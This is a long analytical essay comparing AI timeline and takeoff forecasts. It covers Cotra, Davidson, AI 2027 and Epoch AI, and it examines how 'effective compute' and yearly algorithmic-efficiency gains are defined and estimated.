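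*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that her figures for prices, algorithms and spending are point estimates, so the final distribution doesn't reflect her uncertainty about them. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made much the same complaint, and that the blogger Nostalgebraist said the report's problem was that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Alexander now thinks the figure for algorithms is the main reason the report predicted too late a date. He suggests that using a range instead of a single value might have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

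### Heim separates "compute" from "effective compute"

A year later, in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer on a research programme at Stanford, described the same forecast from the supply side. He wrote that a forecast of this type depends on how much effective compute is available in a given year, which he treats as the product of the cost of compute, spending on compute and algorithmic progress. "Compute" by itself means the physical quantity. Heim explains that forecasts of cost and spending yield "compute and not effective compute", so the result still has to be adjusted for better algorithms.

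The terms match the second form of the inequality, with 2020 as the baseline. Heim lists Cotra's algorithmic term among the factors that determine available compute, although Cotra applied it to the requirement. Moving the term doesn't change the result as long as R then stays at its 2020 value.

He suggests thinking of the adjustment as how much better a FLOP in year Y is than a FLOP in 2020. The phrase is handy but a little misleading, because a multiplication is the same operation in 2030 as in 2020. The training method has improved, by an amount that depends on what the method is for. With Cotra's wording, the forecaster has to say what the compute is required for, which is easier to leave out when talking about "better FLOP".

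Heim focused mainly on hardware and left forecasts of algorithmic progress out of scope, repeating the 16-month result and Cotra's 2 to 3 years. He also broke down her forecast that FLOP per dollar might rise about 144-fold in some twenty years: 3x from more efficient transistors, 6x from chips designed for deep learning, and 8x from manufacturers spreading their costs over longer production runs and similar savings. The 6x includes low-precision arithmetic, which stores each number less exactly so that a chip can process more of them. The border between hardware and algorithms also needs care, because this gain counts as hardware here but is only useful if researchers have training methods that can tolerate the rounding.

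### Can a new paradigm count as cheaper FLOP?

Both forms of the inequality treat a better algorithm as a reduction in the computation needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued against this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imaginary conversations, the first with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec had estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and he forecast strong AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

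Yudkowsky argued that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. Yudkowsky agreed that the hardware AI requires is falling while the hardware available is rising, and that the two lines will cross at some point, as Cotra's inequality also describes. But he denied that anyone knew how to draw the falling line, and he didn't think biology helped. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thought brains and AI systems differ as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy.

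In a later imaginary conversation with Open Philanthropy, he argued that the first system to reach human-level intelligence might not have a parameter count or a number of training examples in Cotra's sense, since an important part of it might not be a neural network. He also suspected that a brain-sized model with GPT-3's architecture would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. If he was right, no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 methods, so R would be infinite and A(t), the old requirement divided by the new one, would have no finite value. This is the extreme case of the astronomical numbers that Hernandez and Brown had warned about.

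Cotra had anticipated part of the objection. She distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that turn an impossible training problem into a feasible one. Her report also describes one expensive route to transformative AI, and she argued that by the time a project could afford it, somebody would probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, A(t) × C(t) ≥ R is a sufficient but not necessary condition, and a new paradigm would only make the forecast too late. But the argument requires the expensive route to work, which Yudkowsky doubted. Cotra presented her median as a central estimate rather than an upper limit, because she thought that shortages of data, problems with robustness and other delays could roughly offset the time saved by cheaper routes.

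Alexander summed up the objection as a paradigm shift that would not fit under "algorithmic progress", like the one that made aeroplanes possible between 1900 and 1920. In 2026 he replied on Astral Codex Ten that no such shift had happened, because the scaling laws had mostly held and the improvement in methods since 2020 could be measured as a multiple of compute. He still credited Yudkowsky with being right about the direction of the error. Yudkowsky had expected AI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would find something else before the 2050s, and the first now looks right.

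Alexander's reply is good evidence about 2020 to 2026, but it can't show whether the last step to transformative AI will also amount to a reduction in the FLOP required. He notes that he was writing before anyone had reached that point. He allows for one break in the trend, around 2024, when developers began having models do much more computation while answering a question. He doesn't think this was the sort of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, and he adds that it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring. Her A(t) covers only the FLOP required for training, so it doesn't count improvements from computing for longer before answering unless someone first works out how much extra training would have had the same effect.

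## Davidson's takeoff model and its successors

Cotra asked when a project could afford to train transformative AI. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long takeoff would last, meaning the time between AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. He calls the endpoint artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could perform practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. His answer depends on how fast effective compute grows, so he counts better algorithms as adding to the supply of compute, whereas Cotra counted them as reducing the amount required.

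### Software, hardware and spending

Davidson calls algorithmic efficiency "software", so effective compute is software times physical compute. For the largest training run at any given time, he splits physical compute into its two factors:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP/$ × dollars spent on FLOP

Their growth rates, written g, therefore add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP/$) + g(dollars spent)

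Davidson's slides for the report, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, apply the sum to the previous decade and to takeoff itself, in OOMs per year:

| Period | Spending | Cheaper compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous decade | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| During takeoff (a guess) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

In the first row, physical compute grew about 4x a year (0.6 OOMs) and effective compute grew 10x (1 OOM). Suppose a forecaster took the 0.6 from records of training runs, added 0.4 for algorithms and then added another 0.1 for cheaper chips. The result would be nearly 13x a year, which is too high because the 0.6 already includes the effect of cheaper chips.

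"Software" covers every improvement in the ideas and algorithms for training AI. Davidson leaves out data and training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. He suggests that a fuller framework might have a gap that developers could cross with either better data or more compute, but notes that, unlike his other inputs, the supply of high-quality data wasn't doubling every one to three years. He also leaves out new paradigms, so developers in his framework reach AGI by improving and scaling up the current kind of machine learning.

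In practice, software progress is hard to separate from improvements in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists data filtering as an example of a software innovation, because a model trained on better text reaches the same performance with less compute. Any estimate of software progress based on the performance of real models will probably include some gains from data, whether or not the forecaster meant to count them.

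### A baseline with time to learn

Davidson's unit of effective compute is a FLOP used with 2020 algorithms. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and his median estimate of that amount is 10^36 FLOP. In a footnote, he allows the experts of 2020 about two to five years to experiment with the larger amount of compute and design a training run, so they would not just be enlarging a 2020 model.

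This is closer to the question Hernandez and Brown gave up on, which was what a strong team could have done with far more compute, than to their "scale up" definition. It could also lead to double counting. During those years the experts would presumably discover some of the improvements that the real field made after 2020. The 10^36 figure already allows for these, so including them in software growth since 2020 would count them twice. If the experts learned no faster than the field did, the overlap would be at most 0.2 to 0.6 OOMs at the 2.5-year doubling time Davidson uses for software. That is small compared with his uncertainty about the requirement itself, which spans many OOMs.

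### One software factor for training and running

A technique can make a model more efficient to train without making it more efficient to run, or vice versa. For example, developers can train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model needs less compute to run, but training it adds to the total training compute.

Davidson tracks the physical compute for training and running AI separately but multiplies both by the same software factor. He estimates that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AGI would take 10^36 FLOP and running one would take 10^16 FLOP per second. If the training run lasts four months, or about 10^7 seconds, its chips supply 10^29 effective FLOP per second. After training, the same chips could run 10^13 copies, which matches his estimate that the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs. The date of the training run doesn't affect this number because software improves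 training and running equally. If algorithms had made training 1,000 times more efficient but running only 100 times more efficient, the same chips could run a tenth as many copies.

A tenfold difference there would hardly change Davidson's results, since he finds that a shortage of compute for running AIs rarely delays automation. It would matter more to someone estimating how much work a fixed set of chips could do.

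A model can also do better by computing for longer before it answers. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He treats this separately from software, as a way to automate all tasks with a training run perhaps 1 to 3 OOMs smaller. Including it makes his best-guess date about five years earlier.

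### Crossing a gap of 4 OOMs

The distance to cover during takeoff is the "effective FLOP gap". This is the effective compute needed to train AGI divided by the amount needed to train AI that could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. Davidson's best guess is a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, from 10^32 to 10^36 effective FLOP, and he considers 1 to 8 plausible.

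He admits that the evidence for this is weak. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, used about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2, and he guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller number. In people, a 10 percent larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a tenfold larger one would add about 120. If a tenfold larger model needs a hundredfold more training compute, that gain would take only 2 OOMs. But people differ from each other much less than AI differs from people, and an AI that is very good at a few things might automate a fifth of all tasks long before it could do the rest.

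For the speed, Davidson first ignores any help from AI. He expects investors to "wake up" once AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, after which four things grow:

- world spending on FLOP doubles every 3 years (0.10 OOMs a year)
- FLOP per dollar doubles every 3 years at first, and later faster (0.10)
- software doubles every 2.2 years (0.14)
- the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest run roughly doubles each year until it reaches a limit (0.31)

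These add up to about 0.65 OOMs a year, which he rounds to 0.7. He gives the growth of the share both as 3x a year and as a continuous rate of 72 percent, which is about 2x a year, but only the second fits his total. The rising share covers about 1 OOM of the gap and then stops contributing. The other factors cover the remaining 3 OOMs at around 0.4 a year, so crossing the whole gap takes about 8 years, an average of 0.5 OOMs a year.

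If AI automates half of the tasks in a research field, people can put twice the effort into each remaining task, so research goes at least twice as fast. In general, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). The AIs can also do far more of their own tasks than people did, which raises the upper limit on the multiplier to 1/(1 − x)³ on Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks. For x = 0.5, output rises to between 2 and 8 times its original level.

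He uses a simple calculation to show how this shortens takeoff. Let y be the part of the distance still to cover, with progress running at a speed of 1/y. At a constant speed of 1, going from y = 0.8 to 0 would take 0.8 units of time. At a speed of 1/y it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times less. His full simulation of the economy, the Full Takeoff Model, gives nearly the same ratio:

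| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, no automation | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, no automation | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

Automation therefore accounts for the fall from 12 years to 5, and the further fall to 3 comes from how Davidson sampled the inputs. He discarded combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research and development, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. He also allowed that AI research might be easier to automate than other work. In the simulations, takeoff lasts between 0.8 and 12.5 years with 80 percent probability. His own range, after adjusting for what the model leaves out, is 0.3 to 20 years, with the same median of 3.

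The slides reach 3 years with a shorter calculation, dividing a gap of 3.5 OOMs by 1.3 OOMs a year. The agreement doesn't independently support the figure, because the same author guessed most of the inputs to both calculations.

### Does a harder last step make the first steps easier?

The Full Takeoff Model needs a compute requirement for every level of automation. Davidson supplies two, for 20 and 100 percent, and the code derives the rest by formula. A critic who read the code objected to the result. If G is the effective FLOP gap, the requirements are:

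- 20 percent of tasks: AGI requirement ÷ G
- 5 percent of tasks: AGI requirement ÷ G^(9.5/7)

The 5 percent requirement is therefore lower than the 20 percent requirement by a factor of G^(2.5/7), or about 27 with Davidson's gap of 10^4. Now suppose we learn that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than expected, but learn nothing new about the easy ones. The AGI requirement rises to 10^39, the gap widens to 10^7 and the 20 percent requirement stays at 10^32. But the 5 percent requirement is now 316 times lower than the 20 percent requirement, so the easiest tasks need about 12 times less compute to automate than before, with no evidence to justify the change.

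When the critic ran this case, investors woke up about 2.5 years earlier. That is close to the 2.7 years it takes to gain a factor of 12 (1.07 OOMs) at 0.4 OOMs a year.

The objection is correct, but it affects the dates more than the length of takeoff. The critic replaced the formula with one that sets the easy requirements relative to the 20 percent level, then tested a case where AI that can do 20 percent of tasks needs only a small trick to do all of them. AGI came 3.4 years earlier than in Davidson's best guess, compared with a little over one year earlier under the original formula. Takeoff lasted only 0.1 years longer than under the original formula.

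Davidson's claim that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI is more open to challenge. He reasons that, for a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap means useful AI arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research. Widening the gap by 1 OOM lowers the 20 percent requirement by 1 OOM, as it should, but the formula also lowers the 5 percent requirement by 1.36 OOM. Some of the predicted acceleration comes from that extra 0.36 OOM, for which he has no separate evidence.

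### Better software on the same chips

Once AI does most AI research, software could improve much faster than anybody can build chips. Several later models hold hardware fixed to study this, so effective compute in them grows exactly as fast as software improves.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes AI going from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which provides the scenario's takeoff estimate, holds training compute fixed. Its definition of software, unlike Davidson's, includes data as well as algorithms, and it doesn't measure progress in orders of magnitude. An early draft, *Pseudocode for the model*, did track effective compute, with each finished experiment multiplying algorithmic efficiency, but in his notes on the draft Lifland was already wondering how to "strip out" the concept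 and work with performance directly.

The published version uses milestones. For each one, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to reach the next without help from AI, and how much the AI they already had would speed them up:

| Step | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Simulated time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5x to 25x | 0.3 years |
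| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years |

(The 4 years apply only if the first superhuman coder isn't already a superhuman researcher, which they thought 15 percent likely.)

The second step would take 19/25, or 0.76, years if the speed-up stayed at 25x, and 0.08 years at 250x. If the speed-up rises exponentially during the step, it takes 0.3 years. A speed-up of 25x means that one week with AI is worth 25 weeks of work by the human staff a fictional leading company would have had, with the same chips but no post-2024 AI systems to speed up their research.

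These inputs are much less certain than the short simulated times suggest. The 80 percent interval for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the interval for the 95-year estimate extends to a million years. One method of estimating the 25x figure gave 417x, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. The two methods they preferred relied on small informal surveys. They say the forecast depends substantially on intuition.

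Like Davidson, they needed a number for diminishing returns. This number, r, is how many times software (or in their version, the value of the AI's work) doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In one of their examples, humans need 10 years of research to automate a median researcher and another 5 to match the best. Going from 10 to 15 years is 0.58 doublings of effort. If that raises the speed-up fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, r is about 4. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, an r above 1 means each doubling comes sooner than the last. Davidson's best guess for r was 2 at the time of his report and later 1.2.

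Kokotajlo and Lifland trace the disagreement to how each side measures software progress. Davidson mostly measured "down", asking how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old result, rather than "up", asking how much more compute old algorithms would need to match a new one. He doubles r to adjust for this, but they think that is too little, because an old method might never reach some new capabilities. They compare it to Magnus Carlsen, who would never beat the best chess engines however long he studied. This is a reasonable objection to a small correction, but it doesn't show how large the correction should be, and their own r of 4 is based on guesses about years of research.

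### Why AI Futures changed its model

*AI 2027* also had a separate timelines model, which estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive and did use effective compute. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that this model wrongly treated AI that makes research twice as fast as if it made software improve twice as fast. That is true when the AI first arrives, but faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the next improvement takes more work. In his extreme example, an AI that could speed up today's research a million times would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to perfect. The takeoff estimate does not have this error because its human-only years already account for ideas getting harder to find.

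Davidson's model includes diminishing returns from the start. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its median date for a superhuman coder is 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the model it replaced, mostly because it handles automated research differently.

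The new model defines effective compute as training compute times software efficiency, with the present-day training process as the baseline. To estimate how much will be enough, AI Futures Project now extrapolates from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, rather than using the brain as a reference. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures a task's length by how long it takes people. Forecasters still have to guess what task length would amount to fully automated coding. The model has no separate term for data and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland sets his own dates later than the model's, partly because data might hold progress back.

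Physical compute can grow in this model. But to ask whether software could take off by itself, the modellers set that growth aside and look at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the podcast Lifland reduces the question to two numbers:

- β: the OOMs of accumulated research needed for one OOM of software efficiency
- M: the OOMs by which research speeds up when better taste comes with one OOM of software efficiency

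If Q is the accumulated research, software efficiency is proportional to Q^(1/β), and the speed of research is proportional to Q^(M/β). Dividing that speed by Q shows that the proportional growth rate of Q varies as Q^(M/β − 1), which rises over time only if M is greater than β. The ratio M/β is therefore the counterpart of r. Lifland's group estimates M from surveys about how much better the top researchers at AI companies are than the median, and from how fast AI has passed through the human range in other fields. Both estimates are rough, but researchers have some direct experience of the gap between top and median researchers.

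### What Forethought counts as a year of progress

Davidson's 2023 report gave a 65 percent chance that software would accelerate by itself for a while after AGI. He and Houlden returned to the question at Forethought, a research group. They estimate that once AI can fully automate AI research, with hardware held fixed, software would at first improve 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they put the chance of further acceleration at about 60 percent. As AI Futures Project points out, Davidson and Houlden base this mainly on trends in how efficiently AI reaches the same performance, so it is a measurement "down" with adjustments.

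Kokotajlo and Lifland report Davidson's forecast as a 50 percent chance of fitting three years of normal AI progress, or roughly 3 to 4 OOMs of effective compute, into one year. Normal AI progress includes growth in physical compute as well as better algorithms. In Davidson's slides, algorithms contributed only 0.4 of the 1 OOM a year, so gaining 3 OOMs from software alone would take seven or eight years at the past rate. Software progress eight times faster would produce 3.2 OOMs in a year, which is consistent with the forecast. A reader who took "three years of progress" to mean three years of software progress would expect only 1.2 OOMs.

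### When the slope of the curve changes

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that a new method is better by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI plots capability against training compute, and a better algorithm shifts the curve to the left by its efficiency gain. As long as the curve keeps its shape, the gain is the same whether it is measured by how much more compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one or by how much less the new one needs to match the old. A new paradigm could instead make the curve steeper, and the two measurements would then differ.

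In a forum exchange, Davidson discussed whether a paradigm shift could bring massive progress without much increase in effective compute. A reader objected that this was impossible by definition, because if capabilities rise, the old methods would need more compute to match them, perhaps an infinite amount, so effective compute must have risen too. Davidson answered that the size of the increase depends on which paradigm you use to measure it. He imagined a new paradigm in which doubling compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Progress worth more than 10 orders of magnitude of effective compute by the old measure might then be worth only a couple by the new one.

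A doubling (0.3 OOMs) in the new paradigm is worth a factor of 1,000 (3 OOMs) in the old one, so each new OOM is worth 10 old ones. The same AI system would therefore count as an improvement of 2 OOMs in the new paradigm and 20 in the old.

Davidson's formula still works as a definition in this case, but its factors are no longer independent. Spending ten times more would raise effective compute by 10 old OOMs, with 1 coming from physical compute. The other 9 would count as software, although nobody had improved an algorithm that year. Adding a software trend to a spending trend, as all these forecasts do in some form, would miss most of the growth.

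The effective FLOP gap would also change, because the baseline would no longer cancel out of the ratio. With Davidson's steeper curve, a gap of 4 old OOMs shrinks to 0.4 new ones, so a developer who had just automated 20 percent of tasks could reach AGI with 2.5 times as much compute. In 2023 he gave a probability of only about 6 percent to a jump of more than ten years in AI progress near the human level, and he added this possibility to his final estimate by hand because the model couldn't produce such a jump.

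In the forum exchange he also described the progress as more than ten years' worth at the pace of 2020 to 2025. That unit doesn't change when the curve gets steeper, but someone has to judge how many years a new capability would have taken at that pace.

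## Epoch AI's estimates from text prediction and from benchmarks

Epoch AI's 2023 forecast of transformative AI, the Direct Approach, took its figure for how fast algorithms improve from image classification. The forecast starts with the "physical FLOP" that a project could buy and adjusts them for better algorithms. The result is "effective FLOP", the amount that the same performance would have taken "if algorithms did not improve". Like the second form of Cotra's inequality, the forecast compares this supply with a fixed requirement, here the FLOP needed with 2023 algorithms.

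Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run of 2023 would cost $61 million and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, for a total of about 2.4 × 10^25 physical FLOP. Effective compute equals physical compute in 2023 because that year is the baseline. If algorithms improved by 0.4 OOMs (2.5x) in a year, the same budget and chips would supply 6 × 10^25 effective FLOP in 2024.

The 0.4 OOMs came from Epoch AI's study of vision models. Progress on transformative models might be faster or slower, so Epoch AI multiplied the rate by a factor based on a poll of its staff. The factor's median was about two-thirds. The default settings give a median date of 2029, which Epoch AI offers as an illustration, not its overall view. A year later, its researchers had estimated a rate for language models.

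### Measuring progress by how well models predict text

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected test results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. For about 230 of these, they had all the data they needed: publication date, parameter count, training data size and a score on one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank.

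The score is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the lower the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the perplexity. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, the prediction error that scaling laws describe.

Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with their Chinchilla model:

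loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, and a, b, α and β are constants. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data.

To include algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow over time even if the real quantities stay the same:

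- N_eff = N × e^(p × years since the baseline)
- D_eff = D × e^(q × years since the baseline)

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. If physical compute is fixed, effective compute grows at the rate p + q, the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

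The values that best fit the data give a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten versions that best predicted models left out of the fit give nearly the same central estimate (7.8 months) but a much wider interval, from 1.6x to 256x a year. Epoch AI now reports an interval of 1.5x to 64x, from updated data.

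The paper gives 8.4 months as the doubling time of effective compute "due only to algorithmic progress", but a few pages later it uses the term to include physical compute too. By its rough extrapolation, physical compute in language models grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023 and algorithms improved 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. Physical compute was doubling every six months, which, combined with the 8.4 months for algorithms, gives effective compute a doubling time of 3.5 months.

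Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only pretraining. It excludes fine-tuning, prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, and search over many possible answers. Their measure would mostly miss the gains from these techniques anyway, because a model can get much better at following instructions or solving problems without getting better at predicting Wikipedia.

It does include better data, which appears in the fit as a rise in effective data. Ho and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of better data from that of using the same data better.

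A more serious problem is that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Some have better methods than others, and if they also have the most compute, the fit can attribute the gains to the wrong cause. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low, with true growth perhaps up to nine times slower than estimated. One of the paper's authors, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, concedes that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

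### Experiments that find less than 100x

The 22,000x figure comes from extending a fitted trend over many years. Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no direct example of a gain of even 10,000x. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find the individual improvements that should add up to 22,000x. They presented their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

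Gundlach and colleagues trained a small transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. With all of them combined, the modern transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

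For methods that were hard to test, they took estimates from the literature: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3x for better data, and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

This leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained. They attribute this gap to improvements, mainly the switch from LSTMs to transformers, that save a larger multiple of compute in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a method that reduces the compute needed by 2x at 10^15 FLOP and by 1,000x at 10^25 FLOP.

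The gap did widen in the experiments. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of a typical notable training run in 2023. At that size, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

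I would put much less weight on that total than on the 76x.<br>

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to the slope they fitted for LSTMs. The conference abstract gives a total of 6,930x, about twice the revised figure.

The yearly rates differ less than the totals. Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000x figure to 2012–2023, which makes it 2.5x a year, while the original paper dates it to 2014–2023, which makes it 3.0x a year. The 3,360x figure is 2.1x a year over eleven years.

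If gains depend on scale, the choice of baseline affects the growth rate as well as the level. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore rejects the usual formula of algorithms times compute, and contrasts it with an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them.

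The 2024 data can't show which formula is right, because Ho and colleagues found that formulas in which the scaling law's exponents change fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

### Reading efficiency from benchmark scores

Most people care more about what a model can do than about how well it predicts Wikipedia. But benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, go out of date quickly. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores no longer show which is better, and old models all score zero on a test hard enough for new ones.

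*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It uses 1,324 scores, with enough overlap between benchmarks to connect models that were never tested on the same one. Each model is assigned a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50 percent when the two are equal, and rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

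They then relate capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models that differ in compute but share algorithms and data. They found three suitable families of four models each, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168.

Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same increase from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. Total capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which at this value of k equals about a 26x increase in effective compute. That increase is the product of about 6x from better methods and about 4.5x from larger training runs.

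The 6x depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

A low k means that extra compute raises capability only a little, so under the formula more of the progress comes from methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 gives such a low value and are suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to drop it. Their overall range is 1x to 50x. They also assume that k stays the same as methods improve, so this estimate, like the one from text prediction, doesn't account for gains that depend on scale.

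The central estimate rises to 9x when it is based on the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models. A developer can set a capability record with mediocre methods and a very large budget, and such a model lowers the trend in b at the capability frontier.

### Catching up with an earlier frontier

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, Scher (2025) asks how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Scher calls this catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the most capable models if compute stayed fixed. A government needs the catch-up rate to estimate how soon many more developers could train a dangerous model, while a forecaster needs the frontier rate to estimate how far automated research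 could push the best models.

Catch-up is easier to measure because people do train models that match earlier ones with less compute. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index from 5 to 65, he listed the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The data run from 2023 to 2025.

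The median of these rates is 16x a year. Scher also calculates a weighted mean, using weights he chose by judgement, and gets 57x, which he rounds to 60x. The mean is higher largely because of the 45-point threshold, where the fitted requirement fell roughly 300x in less than seven months, a rate of 30,000x a year. Without this threshold, the same weights give about 25x.

The 45-point line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with around a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its level, not because training became ten times more efficient in a week. Scher gives Grok 3 as an example of how the method can mislead.

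Rohin Shah, a co-author of the benchmark study, objected that Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the results. Shah withdrew that claim after Scher removed both models and got a mean of 44x and an unchanged median of 16x. Shah agreed that 3x a year was too low, but still thought the method overstated catch-up, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and test questions leak into training data.

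The median is the better summary of these data, because one unusual threshold can't move it far. Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x. Scher and Shah also made similar forecasts for a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released in September 2025. Scher expected the compute needed to match it to fall 20x within a year, and Shah expected about 13x.

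Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix, with a different capability scale. They got a median of about 10x a year and a range of 2x to 400x, and considered it less reliable than their main estimate. Scher replies that k in their main estimate comes from only twelve models. Both criticisms are fair, and neither method has enough data for a precise figure.

### Which gains after pretraining each method includes

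| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gains after pretraining | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | None | about 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | Fine-tuning, reasoning training, longer thinking before an answer | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | The same, plus distillation | 16x to 57x |

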